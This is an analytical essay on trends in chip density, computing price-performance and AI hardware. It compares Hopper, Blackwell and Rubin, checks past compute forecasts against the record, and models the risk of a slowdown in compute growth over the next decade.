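No chip transition in the table comes close to being ten years ahead of its trend. The faster the trend, the larger an advance has to be to get that far ahead. At 17 percent a year, ten years of progress is a 4.8-fold gain. Density doubles every 2.5 years, so one generation would have to raise it 16-fold on top of the expected growth. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight partly because that trend had been so slow.

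AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found discontinuities of at least ten years of progress in 20 of them and at least a hundred years in 15. Ten events clearly broke an established trend by at least a hundred years, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop transatlantic flight. AI Impacts had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so these shares are probably too high for technology in general.

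None of the trends covered chip density or the cost of computing. The closest were telecommunications bandwidth, chess program ratings and image-recognition errors, and none of these three had a ten-year jump. This fits the chip record but supports it only weakly, because the sample is small and the image-recognition data cover only about two years.

The method also misses the largest events in the chip record. It counts only progress that arrives early, so a stall in clock speed is not a discontinuity, however long it lasts. Grace (2020) noted in *Discontinuous progress in history* that growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. In chips, growth rates changed sharply without a jump. The difference may lie in the direction of the change, since a new technology can start faster growth with a jump, while a limit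 usually just slows growth.

AI Impacts studied computing hardware separately. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that computing power per dollar grew about tenfold every four years over a quarter of a century, or 78 percent a year. For 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts found tenfold growth only every 10 to 16 years, or 15 to 26 percent a year. Over a decade, computing power per dollar would grow 316-fold at the earlier rate and 4- to 10-fold at the later one.

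The growth rate of price-performance had changed before. AI Impacts cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found growth of less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent from 1980 until he wrote in 2001. The later slowdown is less certain than it looks, because the older data mostly measure instructions per second, while the newer data measure theoretical arithmetic performance or benchmark scores. For AI chips, the research organisation Epoch AI has since estimated growth of about 49 percent a year, which lies between AI Impacts' two rates.

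### The long density line

The density of leading chips doubled about every 2.5 years for five decades. Those twenty doublings multiplied density by about one million, and on a logarithmic chart the points lie close to a straight line.

A chart with that range makes changes in growth rate hard to see. If it covers a factor of one million, a twofold difference takes up only a twentieth of its height. Suppose density doubles every three years for a decade and then every two years for another decade, so its growth rate rises from 26 to 41 percent a year. After ten years it has grown tenfold, compared with 16-fold for a steady line that doubles every 2.5 years. After twenty years it has grown 323-fold, compared with 256-fold for the line. Over the whole period, density is never more than a factor of 1.6 above or below the line.

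The recent shortfall is larger. Density at TSMC rose only about 1.46-fold over two generations, from 2020 to late 2025, whereas the old trend would have given about 4.6-fold. If TSMC's A14 process adds the planned 1.2-fold gain in 2028, density will have risen 1.75-fold in eight years, an increase that would have taken two years on the old trend.

The exact shortfall is uncertain because these gains come from different kinds of chip, one of them hypothetical, but it is too large for the choice of chip to explain. To return to the trend by 2028, A14 would have to be more than six times as dense as the 2 nm process.

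### Faster generations in the 1990s

The clearest acceleration in the roadmap era came when companies began to introduce chip generations about every two years instead of every three. When the first roadmap appeared in 1992, a generation had lasted three years since the 1960s, according to the National Research Council's workshop report *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). The smallest features shrank from 500 nm in 1992 to 350 nm in 1995, an ordinary three-year step, and the faster schedule began after that. William Spencer, who had led the American research consortium Sematech, told the workshop that the industry had reached one-gigabit memory "by speeding up the generations", without skipping any.

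If each generation doubles density, shortening the interval between generations from three years to two raises growth from 26 to 41 percent a year. This speedup came years before strained silicon or high-k insulators, while engineers were still shrinking the same basic transistor, so a forecaster who watched only for new materials would have missed it.

Gargini describes how Intel shortened its own cycle. In 1989 Intel was about four years behind Japanese companies in manufacturing technology. It saved a year by having its factories copy each new process exactly as the development group had built it. This raised the cost per wafer, because the factories no longer had time to make the process cheaper, but Intel could afford it because its microprocessors sold at high margins.

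The economist Dale Jorgenson linked the cycle to growth in the whole economy. Jorgenson (2001) argued that computer prices fell faster after 1995 because the decline in chip prices had sped up even more. He attributed that to the shift from a three-year to a two-year cycle under stronger competition. Forecasters at the time expected chip prices to keep falling for at least another decade, but he warned that the faster decline could be temporary. So growth forecasts that assumed rapidly falling computer prices depended on how long the industry could keep up the two-year cycle.

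Density affects prices because the manufacturing cost of a transistor is the cost of processing an area of silicon divided by the number of transistors on it (JEITA, 2004). If the cost per area stays the same and density doubles every three years, the cost per transistor falls by 21 percent a year. With a doubling every two years, it falls by 29 percent a year.

Kenneth Flamm's later evidence agrees well with this. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2018) estimates that the cost of making a transistor fell by an average of 20 to 30 percent a year. The summary of the published chapter adds that this held "while it lasted".

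The end of that period is hard to date from prices. The official American price index for semiconductors fell steeply from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, but hardly fell in the years before 2015. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argue in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that the index had become misleading because Intel had changed how it priced its processors.

The index follows the price of each model over time. Suppose a company used to cut the price of old models when a faster one appeared, but now keeps every model at $300 until that model is discontinued. If the next model also costs $300 and is 40 percent faster, the index shows no change, although the price of a given amount of performance has fallen by 29 percent. A sudden change of slope in a price series can therefore come from a change in how a company sets its prices.

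### Why stepwise changes can produce a smooth line

Chipmakers have a long time to prepare for each change. In the talk that McLellan reported, Gargini said a new technology needs about ten years of academic and laboratory research before chipmakers and equipment suppliers take it into production. The whole process takes up to 15 years, and extra money rarely shortens it. If factories need a new idea every two years and each idea takes twelve years to develop, about six have to be in development at once. When one is late, another may be ready to take its place.

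These lead times have made some good forecasts possible. McLellan recalls that at a 2015 course, industry experts, from IBM as he remembers, predicted that 5 nm transistors would still be much like FinFETs. They reasoned that none of the academic alternatives could reach mass production before about 2025. TSMC's 5 nm process did use FinFETs, although Samsung introduced nanosheets in 2022.

Early warnings were also common. In 1971, Gargini recounts, Carver Mead of Caltech calculated that gate insulators thinner than about 5 nm would leak too much for many uses. By 1991 Gordon Moore was asking what the industry would do about it, and nobody was willing to act. Lower voltages and other workarounds let manufacturers go down to 1.2 nm, so Mead was right about the limit but placed it too early.

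Lead time explains how a successor can be ready, but not why each one brings roughly the usual gain. One reason may be that companies choose when to switch. A technology often improves along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a limit. A company can keep improving by moving to the next technology before the old one's curve flattens, which is called technology jumping.

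If the old and new technologies both improve gradually and the company switches when the new one becomes slightly better, the rate of improvement changes at the switch but performance does not jump. Layered flash fits this pattern, since its first generation brought no jump in density.

A jump is more likely if something keeps a new technology from competing until it is far better than the old one. Grace gives transatlantic flight as an example. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but could not compete with ships until they had enough range to cross the ocean. By 1919 they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Chipmakers face fewer such thresholds, because they can sell a chip that is only 15 percent better than the last one.

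Technology jumping keeps growth steady only if a successor with a higher limit arrives in time. When clock speeds stalled, multicore processors were only a partial substitute. The idea that jumps sustain growth is also hard to refute, because any continued growth can be described as a successful jump and any slowdown as a missing successor. To test it, forecasters would have to name the successor and its limit in advance.

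Another explanation is that each generation combines many small changes. If a generation's total gain is the sum of n independent improvements of similar size, and the typical uncertainty in each is half its average, the relative uncertainty of the total is 0.5/√n. This falls from 50 percent with one improvement to 12.5 percent with 16, because good and bad surprises largely cancel out.

Intel's breakdown of its 45 nm generation only partly supports this explanation. Stronger p-type transistors supplied most of the improvement in gate delay, so one group of changes dominated. Intel also lowered the supply voltage, giving up some of the possible speed gain to reduce energy use. Engineers can smooth progress by using an unexpectedly large gain to improve something else. Similar breakdowns for a dozen generations at several companies would show whether the total improvement varies less than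 its parts, as the explanation requires.

The roadmap's common timetable may also have kept progress steady, and it probably reduced delays. But it cannot have created the exponential trend, because density had followed it for about two decades before the first roadmap. The 1990s acceleration also broke with the three-year cycle in use when the roadmap began. Gargini argued that the whole industry has to agree on one solution for each change. The nanosheet era does not fit this well, because Intel, Samsung and TSMC introduced similar changes in different orders.

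Steady progress may also have required steadily growing effort. Gargini puts the cost of a fully equipped factory at $600–800 million in the 1990s and well over $2–3 billion by 2002–2003, and McLellan puts it at about $10 billion in 2017. Under Moore's second law, also called Rock's law, the cost doubles every four years.

Suppose effort doubles every four years, but each unit of effort brings half as much improvement as it did four years earlier. Growth then stays constant even though progress is becoming harder. A chart of density alone would not show the growing difficulty until spending stopped rising fast enough to offset it.

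Factory costs are only a rough guide to research effort, because new factories also produce more wafers and a company can spread the cost over larger sales. Data on research staff and budgets would better test whether rising effort sustains the trend. If it does, cuts in research should slow progress several years later, including at companies that have reached no new physical limit.

Averaging across companies explains some of the smoothness in speed and power, but it isn't the main cause of the smoothness in density. High-k insulators and FinFETs each took years to spread from Intel to its rivals, so speed and power improved more gradually across the industry than at any one company. Density rose smoothly even at Intel alone, roughly doubling in each generation from 90 nm to 32 nm.

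Grace expected narrow measures to be jumpier than broad ones but was not sure. A broad record can change abruptly when a narrow trend overtakes it, even if both trends are smooth. So whether averaging hides jumps depends on whether a measure covers the whole industry or only the best product.

### Statistical models of progress

Statistical tests can reject a constant growth rate more easily than they can identify what should replace it. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six measures of storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, three of them per dollar. They kept only the points that set a new record, to avoid mixing leading and ordinary products. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

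They used a curve that includes the exponential as a special case:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the starting level and initial pace. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential, exp(α + βt). If λ is negative, growth accelerates and the doubling time falls by about 0.69 × |λ| years a year. With λ = −0.1, a doubling time of four years would shrink by 0.7 years per decade and reach zero after 58 years.

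Nagy and colleagues found a negative λ and rejected the plain exponential in all six series. The doubling time on such a curve eventually reaches zero, which is physically impossible, so the growth has to break down at some point. They could not say when, because the estimated dates were too uncertain.

They also tried an exponential whose growth rate changes once, and one whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. After they allowed for its extra parameters, the single-change model scored best in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to decide between the models. The data could therefore reflect either gradual acceleration or an abrupt change of slope.

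The tests provide little evidence about level jumps, because all the models were continuous curves and the one with a single change let only the slope change. The series also run from mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, so they describe the history of computing more than the roadmap era. AI Impacts found slower growth from 2011 to 2017, which is evidence against continued acceleration. A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, still treats a thousandfold gain in seven years as a serious possibility, though its author admits not knowing how hardware could achieve it.

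A different approach is to model progress as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of performance rises by an average amount μ plus a random shock ε:

log y(t + 1) = log y(t) + μ + ε.

If density suddenly doubles, a forecaster who trusts a fixed trend line expects it to return to that line. In this model, a random walk, the jump is permanent, so the forecast continues at the usual rate from the new level.

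The random walk also shows how uncertainty grows. Suppose the shocks are independent with standard deviation σ, and a forecaster estimates μ from m years of data. The standard deviation of the forecast error after h years is

σ × √(h + h²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing μ exactly. If σ is 0.15 and the forecaster has 20 years of data, the error is 0.38 after five years and 0.58 after ten. Converted from natural logs, the typical range is a factor of 1.5 above or below the forecast after five years and 1.8 after ten.

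These ranges assume that the drift stays the same, an assumption that would have failed for clock speed. Starting from 4 GHz in 2007 and the old growth rate of 40 percent a year, the model would have forecast 42 GHz for 2014. With the same σ and 20 years of data, the actual 4 GHz would have been about five standard deviations below that forecast. Random shocks of the usual size almost never add up to such a large miss, so a forecaster would need a model in which the drift can change.

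## Forecasting compute for AI

In recent years, AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year. Denser transistors account for only part of that growth. Chipmakers have also put more silicon into each product, used lower-precision numbers, and designed circuits for neural network arithmetic. Some of these methods are close to their limits, so it is risky to assume that growth will continue at this rate. So far, higher spending has added more computing power than better chips have.

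### Current growth rates

An AI chip's performance is the number of additions or multiplications it can do per second, which depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that performance with 16-bit numbers grew 36 percent a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives growth of about 60 percent a year since 2015, which includes gains from using fewer bits per number. The supercomputer figure in the table comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the rest come from Epoch AI.

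| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, AI chips sold in 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Performance per dollar, chip generations since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Performance per chip, formats allowed to change | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Performance per chip, 16-bit numbers | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Performance per watt, leading chips | 29–40% | 2.1–2.7 years |
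| Performance per watt, AI supercomputers | 34% | 2.4 years |

The range for leading chips comes from an inconsistency in Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI says efficiency grows roughly 40 percent a year but doubles every 2.7 years, which equals 29 percent a year. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) also gives the higher rate, with a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's own example is closer to the lower rate, since Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, or 32 percent more each year.

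Growth in performance per dollar has been uneven. According to Epoch AI, it was only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 1.8-fold gain and the second a thousandfold one, so a forecaster with only 18 months of data could have predicted too little growth or too much. Even with the full three years of data, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent a year, or 22-fold to 159-fold over a decade.

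Grace (2017) had the same difficulty checking whether computing was still getting cheaper at the old rate. Large errors in single data points matter little on long-run charts, which cover ten or more orders of magnitude, but over a few years they can hide half an order of magnitude of real progress.

Profit margins also affect performance per dollar. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's data, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' prices while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia cut its margin, performance per dollar would jump without any change in the chips.

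AI chips may soon stop gaining speed from shorter number formats. Over about a decade, AI developers went from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. This change alone made chips four to eight times as fast, a gain of 15 to 23 percent a year. Without it, annual growth of 60 percent would have been 30 to 39 percent, in line with Rahman's figure. Epoch AI judges that developers had taken most of the easy gains by 2025. If formats stop shrinking, growth per chip should fall to 30 to 39 percent a year even if transistors keep improving as before.

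### From Hopper to Blackwell

Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation of 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The Blackwell processor in its GB200 system, introduced in 2024, has 208 billion on two pieces, each about as large as the H100's. TSMC makes both on versions of its 4 nm process. The H100 can do 1.98 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Blackwell can do 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations or 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second.

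| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2.0 |
| More transistors on each piece | 1.3 |
| 8-bit operations per transistor | 0.97 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | 2.0 |
| Peak operations per second | About 5 |

Density contributed a factor of 1.3 at most, or about 16 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The larger package and the shorter number format contributed about 43 percent each. At a fixed number format, performance per transistor fell slightly.

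The larger package helps much less with energy and cost. 8-bit performance rose 2.53-fold, but the power limit rose 1.71-fold, from 700 to 1,200 watts, so performance per watt improved only 1.47-fold. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post on an analysis by SemiAnalysis, gives the same 47 percent improvement. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar rose 1.76-fold relative to the H100 at its 2025 price. That measure multiplies operations by their bit width, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise it.

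The gain from Blackwell to its successor, Rubin, owes more to the manufacturing process. According to gu-log, Rubin's 8-bit performance per watt is 1.83 times Blackwell's. TSMC makes Rubin on a 3 nm process, whose announced power saving over 5 nm would raise performance per watt by a factor of up to 1.43 and could account for about three-fifths of Rubin's gain. The process's share of the gain therefore varies a good deal from one generation to the next.

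Advertised gains can be far larger than those in the specifications. Axios' *Future of Energy* repeats claims that Blackwell delivers "up to 50 times" Hopper's performance per watt and that Rubin will deliver up to ten times Blackwell's. Such best-case figures can combine improvements in the chip itself with better memory, networking and software. Some of these gains are useful to buyers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who confuses the two measures can be off by a factor of 1.8 after one year.

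### Smooth trends and models with a break

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI developers could afford enough computation to train a system comparable to the human brain. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* notes that Cotra expected prices to level off after falling about a millionfold from their 2020 level. A fall that large takes 20 halvings, or 50 years at this pace, so the expected leveling off hardly affects a forecast for the next decade.

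Cotra's rate matches the growth in performance per dollar across chip generations since the early 2010s but is slower than the growth in 2023–2025. Over ten years it gives a 16-fold gain, compared with 54-fold at 49 percent a year.

Epoch AI's 2022 model allows for an earlier stop. Its researchers studied 1,948 graphics processors (GPUs) from 2006 to 2021 and found that two variables explained nearly all the progress in speed. These were the number of cores N and the process size s in nanometres. The fitted formula for peak 32-bit operations per second, P, is

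log₁₀ P = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀ N − 0.40 × log₁₀ s.

In the data, the number of cores grew by 29 percent a year and transistor size shrank by 14 percent a year, which together raise processing speed by 34 percent a year. Once transistor size reaches a physical limit, only the number of cores can grow, and growth in speed slows to 27 percent a year. Growth stops when designers can no longer build cores from fewer transistors. Epoch AI's median estimates are 2030 for the slowdown and 2033 for the end of growth, with a final speed of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

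The weak point is s, the transistor size, for which Epoch AI used the node name because the two had shrunk together. It set the hard limit at 0.7 nm, close to the size of a silicon atom. But imec's roadmap includes generations called A5 and A3, or 0.5 and 0.3 nm, with gate pitches of about 40 nm. Node names can fall below that limit while every part of the transistor stays much larger, so the date of the first break depends partly on a naming convention.

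The model also leaves out stacked chips and tensor cores. Tensor cores are the circuits that do most of the matrix arithmetic in AI, and with them the H100 could already do nearly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second in 2022. AI performance could therefore keep rising even if ordinary 32-bit speed levels off.

In *The Transistor Cliff*, an essay written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, Constantin makes a similar mistake about size. Constantin cites a minimum gate length of 4 to 5 nm and expects the industry to reach it by about 2030, but the 2020 IRDS listed a gate length of 12 nm for 2028.

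Constantin's estimate of a memory limit has already proved too low. DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, had grown 30-fold in 20 years, or 19 percent a year. Constantin calculated that the compute for the largest training runs could grow only threefold by 2030 if that rate continued and developers at most doubled the time spent moving data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute has grown fivefold every year since 2020.

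Chipmakers got past the limit by connecting more high-bandwidth memory to each processor. Bandwidth grew by a factor of 2.4 in two years, from 3.35 terabytes per second in the H100 to 8 in the GB200's processors. Developers also split training across more chips, each with its own memory. Constantin had discussed both high-bandwidth memory and software that needs less data, but expected cost and heat to make further gains difficult.

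More recent AI forecasts differ in whether they let the growth of compute change.

| Forecast | Assumption about hardware or compute | Break allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Price halves every 2.5 years | Only a distant levelling-off |
| Epoch AI's GPU model, 2022 | Speed grows until it meets two limits | Yes |
| AI 2027, 2025 | World AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027 | No |
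| *AI 2030*, 2025 | Current trends continue to 2030 | Only as a risk |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Growth in compute can slow | Yes |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Spending cannot keep up its pace after about 2029 | Yes |

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also assumes that the leading company's share of world compute grows 1.5-fold a year. Combined with growth in world compute, this means the company's own compute grows 3.4-fold a year. A constant rate is easier to defend over less than three years than over ten, because chipmakers and data-centre builders have already planned much of the supply for the next few years. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* considers continued exponential growth feasible until 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons for a break in the trend.

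In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute growth slows as companies run into limits on chip production, investment and energy. The model does not include AI speeding up hardware research. Partly for this reason, one of its authors adjusts the results by hand, raising from 43 to 60 percent the chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within three years. Two older models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, do include the automation of hardware research.

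Slower growth in compute can substantially lower forecasts of what AI can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate, which has doubled every seven months. In its model, progress in algorithms also depends on computing power for experiments, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of this task length. The doubling time rises to 14 months, and the gain over three years falls from 35-fold to 6-fold. The calculation assumes that AI will not improve its own software fast enough to make up for scarce hardware.

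### Three forecasts checked against the record

In late 2021 the LessWrong author Veedrac argued that computing for AI still had much room to grow. Veedrac read the IRDS as implying about one billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, about 20 times the density of the Nvidia GPUs then on sale, and expected progress to roughly match the roadmap until then. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have about 130 million per square millimetre, a 2.6-fold gain. This part of the forecast will almost certainly fail, because reaching a billion by 2028 would take another 7.7-fold increase, and TSMC expects its next two generations to increase density less than 1.5-fold in total.

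The broader argument did better, and *the pace of progress 4 years later* is Veedrac's own review of it.

| Claim in 2021 | Result by late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Transistor density is robust | Below trend, with only about 35 percent more density since Apple's M1 chip of 2020 |
| AI performance will rise with transistor density | It rose much faster, for other reasons |
| Connections between chips will keep improving | The ambitious targets seem to have been met |
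| New memory technologies could replace DRAM | Most went quiet, and ordinary DRAM survived |
| Developers could spend far more on computers | They did |

Veedrac concluded that the post had given too much weight to the number of candidate technologies. With ten possible replacements for DRAM, success had seemed likely, but new nanotechnologies fail so often that having many candidates helped less than expected. According to *the pace of progress 4 years later*, the likeliest solution is usually "the most boringly normal" one.

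Commenting on the 2021 post, Jacob Cannell gave a 65 percent chance that standard AI chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance of about a hundredfold gain. Veedrac was more pessimistic. Cannell later split the tenfold gain into a factor of about two from manufacturing and five from matrix circuits that use numbers with fewer bits.

The forecast's grade depends on what counts as an operation. *the pace of progress 4 years later* gives an estimate, made with the AI model Claude, of 2.9-fold growth at fixed 16-bit and 8-bit formats. If that pace continues, growth would reach about eightfold by 2028, just short of tenfold. If Rubin adds the 83 percent that gu-log reports, total growth would reach 5.3-fold, and the next generation would need to add another factor of 1.9 to reach tenfold.

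If the comparison allows different number formats, chips passed a tenfold gain in operations per joule in 2024. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 400 watts, and the B200 does 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts, or 11.5 times as many per joule. This comparison is fairer to Cannell's forecast because he expected most of the gain to come from circuits for low-precision numbers. A hundredfold gain by 2028 looks very unlikely by either measure.

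In his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Erik DeBenedictis forecast the energy of one logic operation in units of kT, the typical thermal energy of a particle. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At the time, a logic operation in a supercomputer, including the wires, took about 50,000 kT. He expected this to fall to a plateau near 10,000 kT by about 2024, mainly through lower supply voltages. He then expected a new approach to bring it down to 2,000 kT by 2030. The total gain would be 25-fold, far short of the 1,024-fold gain from ten doublings.

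Even this now looks too optimistic for single logic operations. TSMC's announced power savings at 3 nm and 2 nm combine to double energy efficiency in five years, a gain of 15 percent a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve tenfold in sixteen years. DeBenedictis had considered a supply of 0.3 volts, but advanced processors still run at roughly twice that.

He was too pessimistic about whole calculations. AI supercomputers improved their performance per watt by 34 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and at that rate a 25-fold gain takes 11 years. Better design and numbers with fewer bits let each calculation use fewer logic operations.

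DeBenedictis had allowed for this in his forecasts of performance per dollar. He started from the Titan supercomputer's 181 million operations per second per dollar. By 2030 he expected a 25-fold gain if computer design stayed the same, a 100-fold gain if it improved, and possibly 1,000-fold or more for machines built for AI. At the end of 2025 the average AI chip delivered about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar in Epoch AI's data. Counted as 8-bit operations, that is 175 billion, nearly 1,000 times Titan's figure. But Titan's operations used 64-bit numbers, and adjusting for bit width reduces the gain to about 120-fold. Both figures overstate the gain, because Titan's price covered the whole machine and Epoch AI's prices cover only the chips.

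### A ten-year forecast with a possible slowdown

If performance per dollar grows by 30 percent a year, close to its rate since the early 2010s, it will be 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8 times as high after ten years.

A forecast can get the date of a transition wrong. If a new technology arrives two years late and growth stops completely while buyers wait, only eight years of growth remain. The gain is then 8.2-fold, lower than forecast by a factor of 1.3² = 1.7. The error from a two-year delay is at most this large, and usually smaller because chipmakers find other improvements in the meantime.

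A lasting slowdown can do more damage. Suppose that each year there is a 7 percent chance that growth falls to 10 percent a year for good. If the fall comes after t years, the ten-year gain is

1.3^t × 1.1^(10 − t).

The chance that growth is still at its old rate after t years is 0.93^t. It reaches 90 percent at t = ln(0.9)/ln(0.93) = 1.45 years, so there is a 10 percent chance of a slowdown before then. The tenth percentile of the forecast is therefore

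1.3^1.45 × 1.1^8.55 = 3.3.

The chance of no slowdown in all ten years is 0.93¹⁰, or 48 percent. The median is 12.8, only slightly below the smooth forecast, because in half of the cases a slowdown either never comes or comes in the last few months. The mean is lower, at 9.8, so publishing only the median would hide nearly all of the risk.

The next table varies the assumptions.

| Growth now | Yearly chance of a slowdown | Growth afterwards | Tenth percentile | Median |
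|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 10% | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 30% | 7% | 10% | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| 30% | 15% | 10% | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 30% | 7% | 0% | 1.5 | 12.3 |
| 30% | 7% | 20% | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| 49% | 7% | 10% | 4.0 | 47 |

Raising current growth from 30 to 49 percent nearly quadruples the median but barely changes the tenth percentile, because in the bad cases most of the decade comes after the slowdown. The tenth percentile depends mainly on how much growth continues after that. It is 7.0 if growth continues at 20 percent a year, as it might if designers can keep improving chips without denser transistors, and 1.5 if progress stops altogether.

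Ordinary yearly shocks in the random-walk model typically move a ten-year forecast up or down by a factor of 1.8, whereas an early slowdown lowers it by a factor of more than four.

The 7 percent chance is a judgement, equivalent to about one slowdown every 14 years. The historical record supports a figure of roughly that size but not a precise one, because clock speed, DRAM and SRAM slowed at different times and for different reasons. Growth can also speed up, as density growth did when chip generations became shorter in the 1990s. If annual growth rose from 30 to 45 percent halfway through the decade, the total gain would be 24-fold.

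### Reading a roadmap as evidence

A forecaster can start by checking which roadmap entries already have a known solution. A forecast that depends on entries marked red in the ITRS tables, meaning no solution is known, should have a much wider range than one that relies on tools already in use. The forecaster also needs to check whether entries conflict with one another. A simple check of power against frequency would have exposed the error in the ITRS clock-speed projections.

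Comparing editions of the roadmap shows how much to trust a date. If a target is n years away and its date slips by a fraction s of a year for every year that passes, it will take n/(1 − s) years to arrive. For example, a target eight years away that slips by half a year each year takes 16 years. For EUV in 2015, s was close to 0, since customers were already processing wafers and it arrived on the date then given. The 8 nm half-pitch moved from 2028 to 2033 in about five years, so s was about 1 and the formula gives no arrival date. The same is true of stacked transistors. For such entries, the roadmap is better evidence that the target is at least eight years away than that it will arrive in any particular year.

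The roadmap entry must also match the quantity being forecast. Density at TSMC grew by about 8 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, while the 16-bit performance of AI chips grew by 36 percent a year over a longer period. If density growth had contributed its full 8 percent and then stopped, performance would still grow by about 26 percent a year. After ten years, performance would be lower by a factor of about 2.1 than if density had kept growing. These estimates are rough because designers need spare transistors for many other improvements.

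For an owner with a fixed supply of electricity, the entry for switching energy matters more. The 2020 IRDS implied that switching energy would improve by only about 4 percent a year until 2034. Performance per watt has grown by about 30 percent a year. For similar growth to continue, most of it would have to come from design, packaging and number formats, and the gains from number formats are nearly exhausted.

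Physical limits are further away than most roadmap entries. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that training runs of more than 10³⁵ operations would probably need radical changes, such as adiabatic circuits, which recover much of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. A developer whose training runs started at 10²⁷ operations and grew fivefold a year would reach that level in about 11 years, but would almost certainly run out of money first.

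### Spending and hardware

Growth in training compute depends much more on budgets than on chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020 the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost 3.5-fold. Better hardware and other savings have therefore raised compute per dollar by a factor of 1.43 a year (5/3.5). On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth in compute.

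Hardware matters more for the world's total supply. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, spending must grow about 1.7-fold, and better chips account for 44 percent of the growth in computing power.

At the largest companies, growth in spending can increase computing power more than any single chip generation does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That tripling adds more computing power in one year than the 2.3-fold improvement in performance per dollar from the H100 to the GB300.

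Such growth in spending can't continue for long. If OpenAI kept tripling its budget each year, it would spend about $1.35 trillion in 2029 and $4 trillion in 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extends a slower trend, with the cost of the leading supercomputer growing 1.9-fold a year. By June 2030, the leading supercomputer would cost $200 billion, contain two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power, 30 times as much as the largest in March 2025.

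Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds about a year to the time between deciding to build a system and having it working. For OpenAI, this would delay a trillion-dollar stock of computing equipment from about 2030 to about 2035. Memory shortages can cause further delays even if chip designs keep improving.

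Compute growth has slowed before without any change in chip technology. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed during the past decade, and estimates the rate after 2018 at 4.2-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028* expects a larger slowdown around 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. It estimates that repeating this decade's increase in training compute would take until about 2050 without ever-larger budgets.

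If spending on training stopped growing, the rate of hardware progress would matter much more than it does now. Training compute that grows fivefold a year rises a thousandfold in 4.3 years. With a constant budget and training time, the same increase would take 17 years if performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, 26 years at 30 percent, and 72 years at 10 percent.
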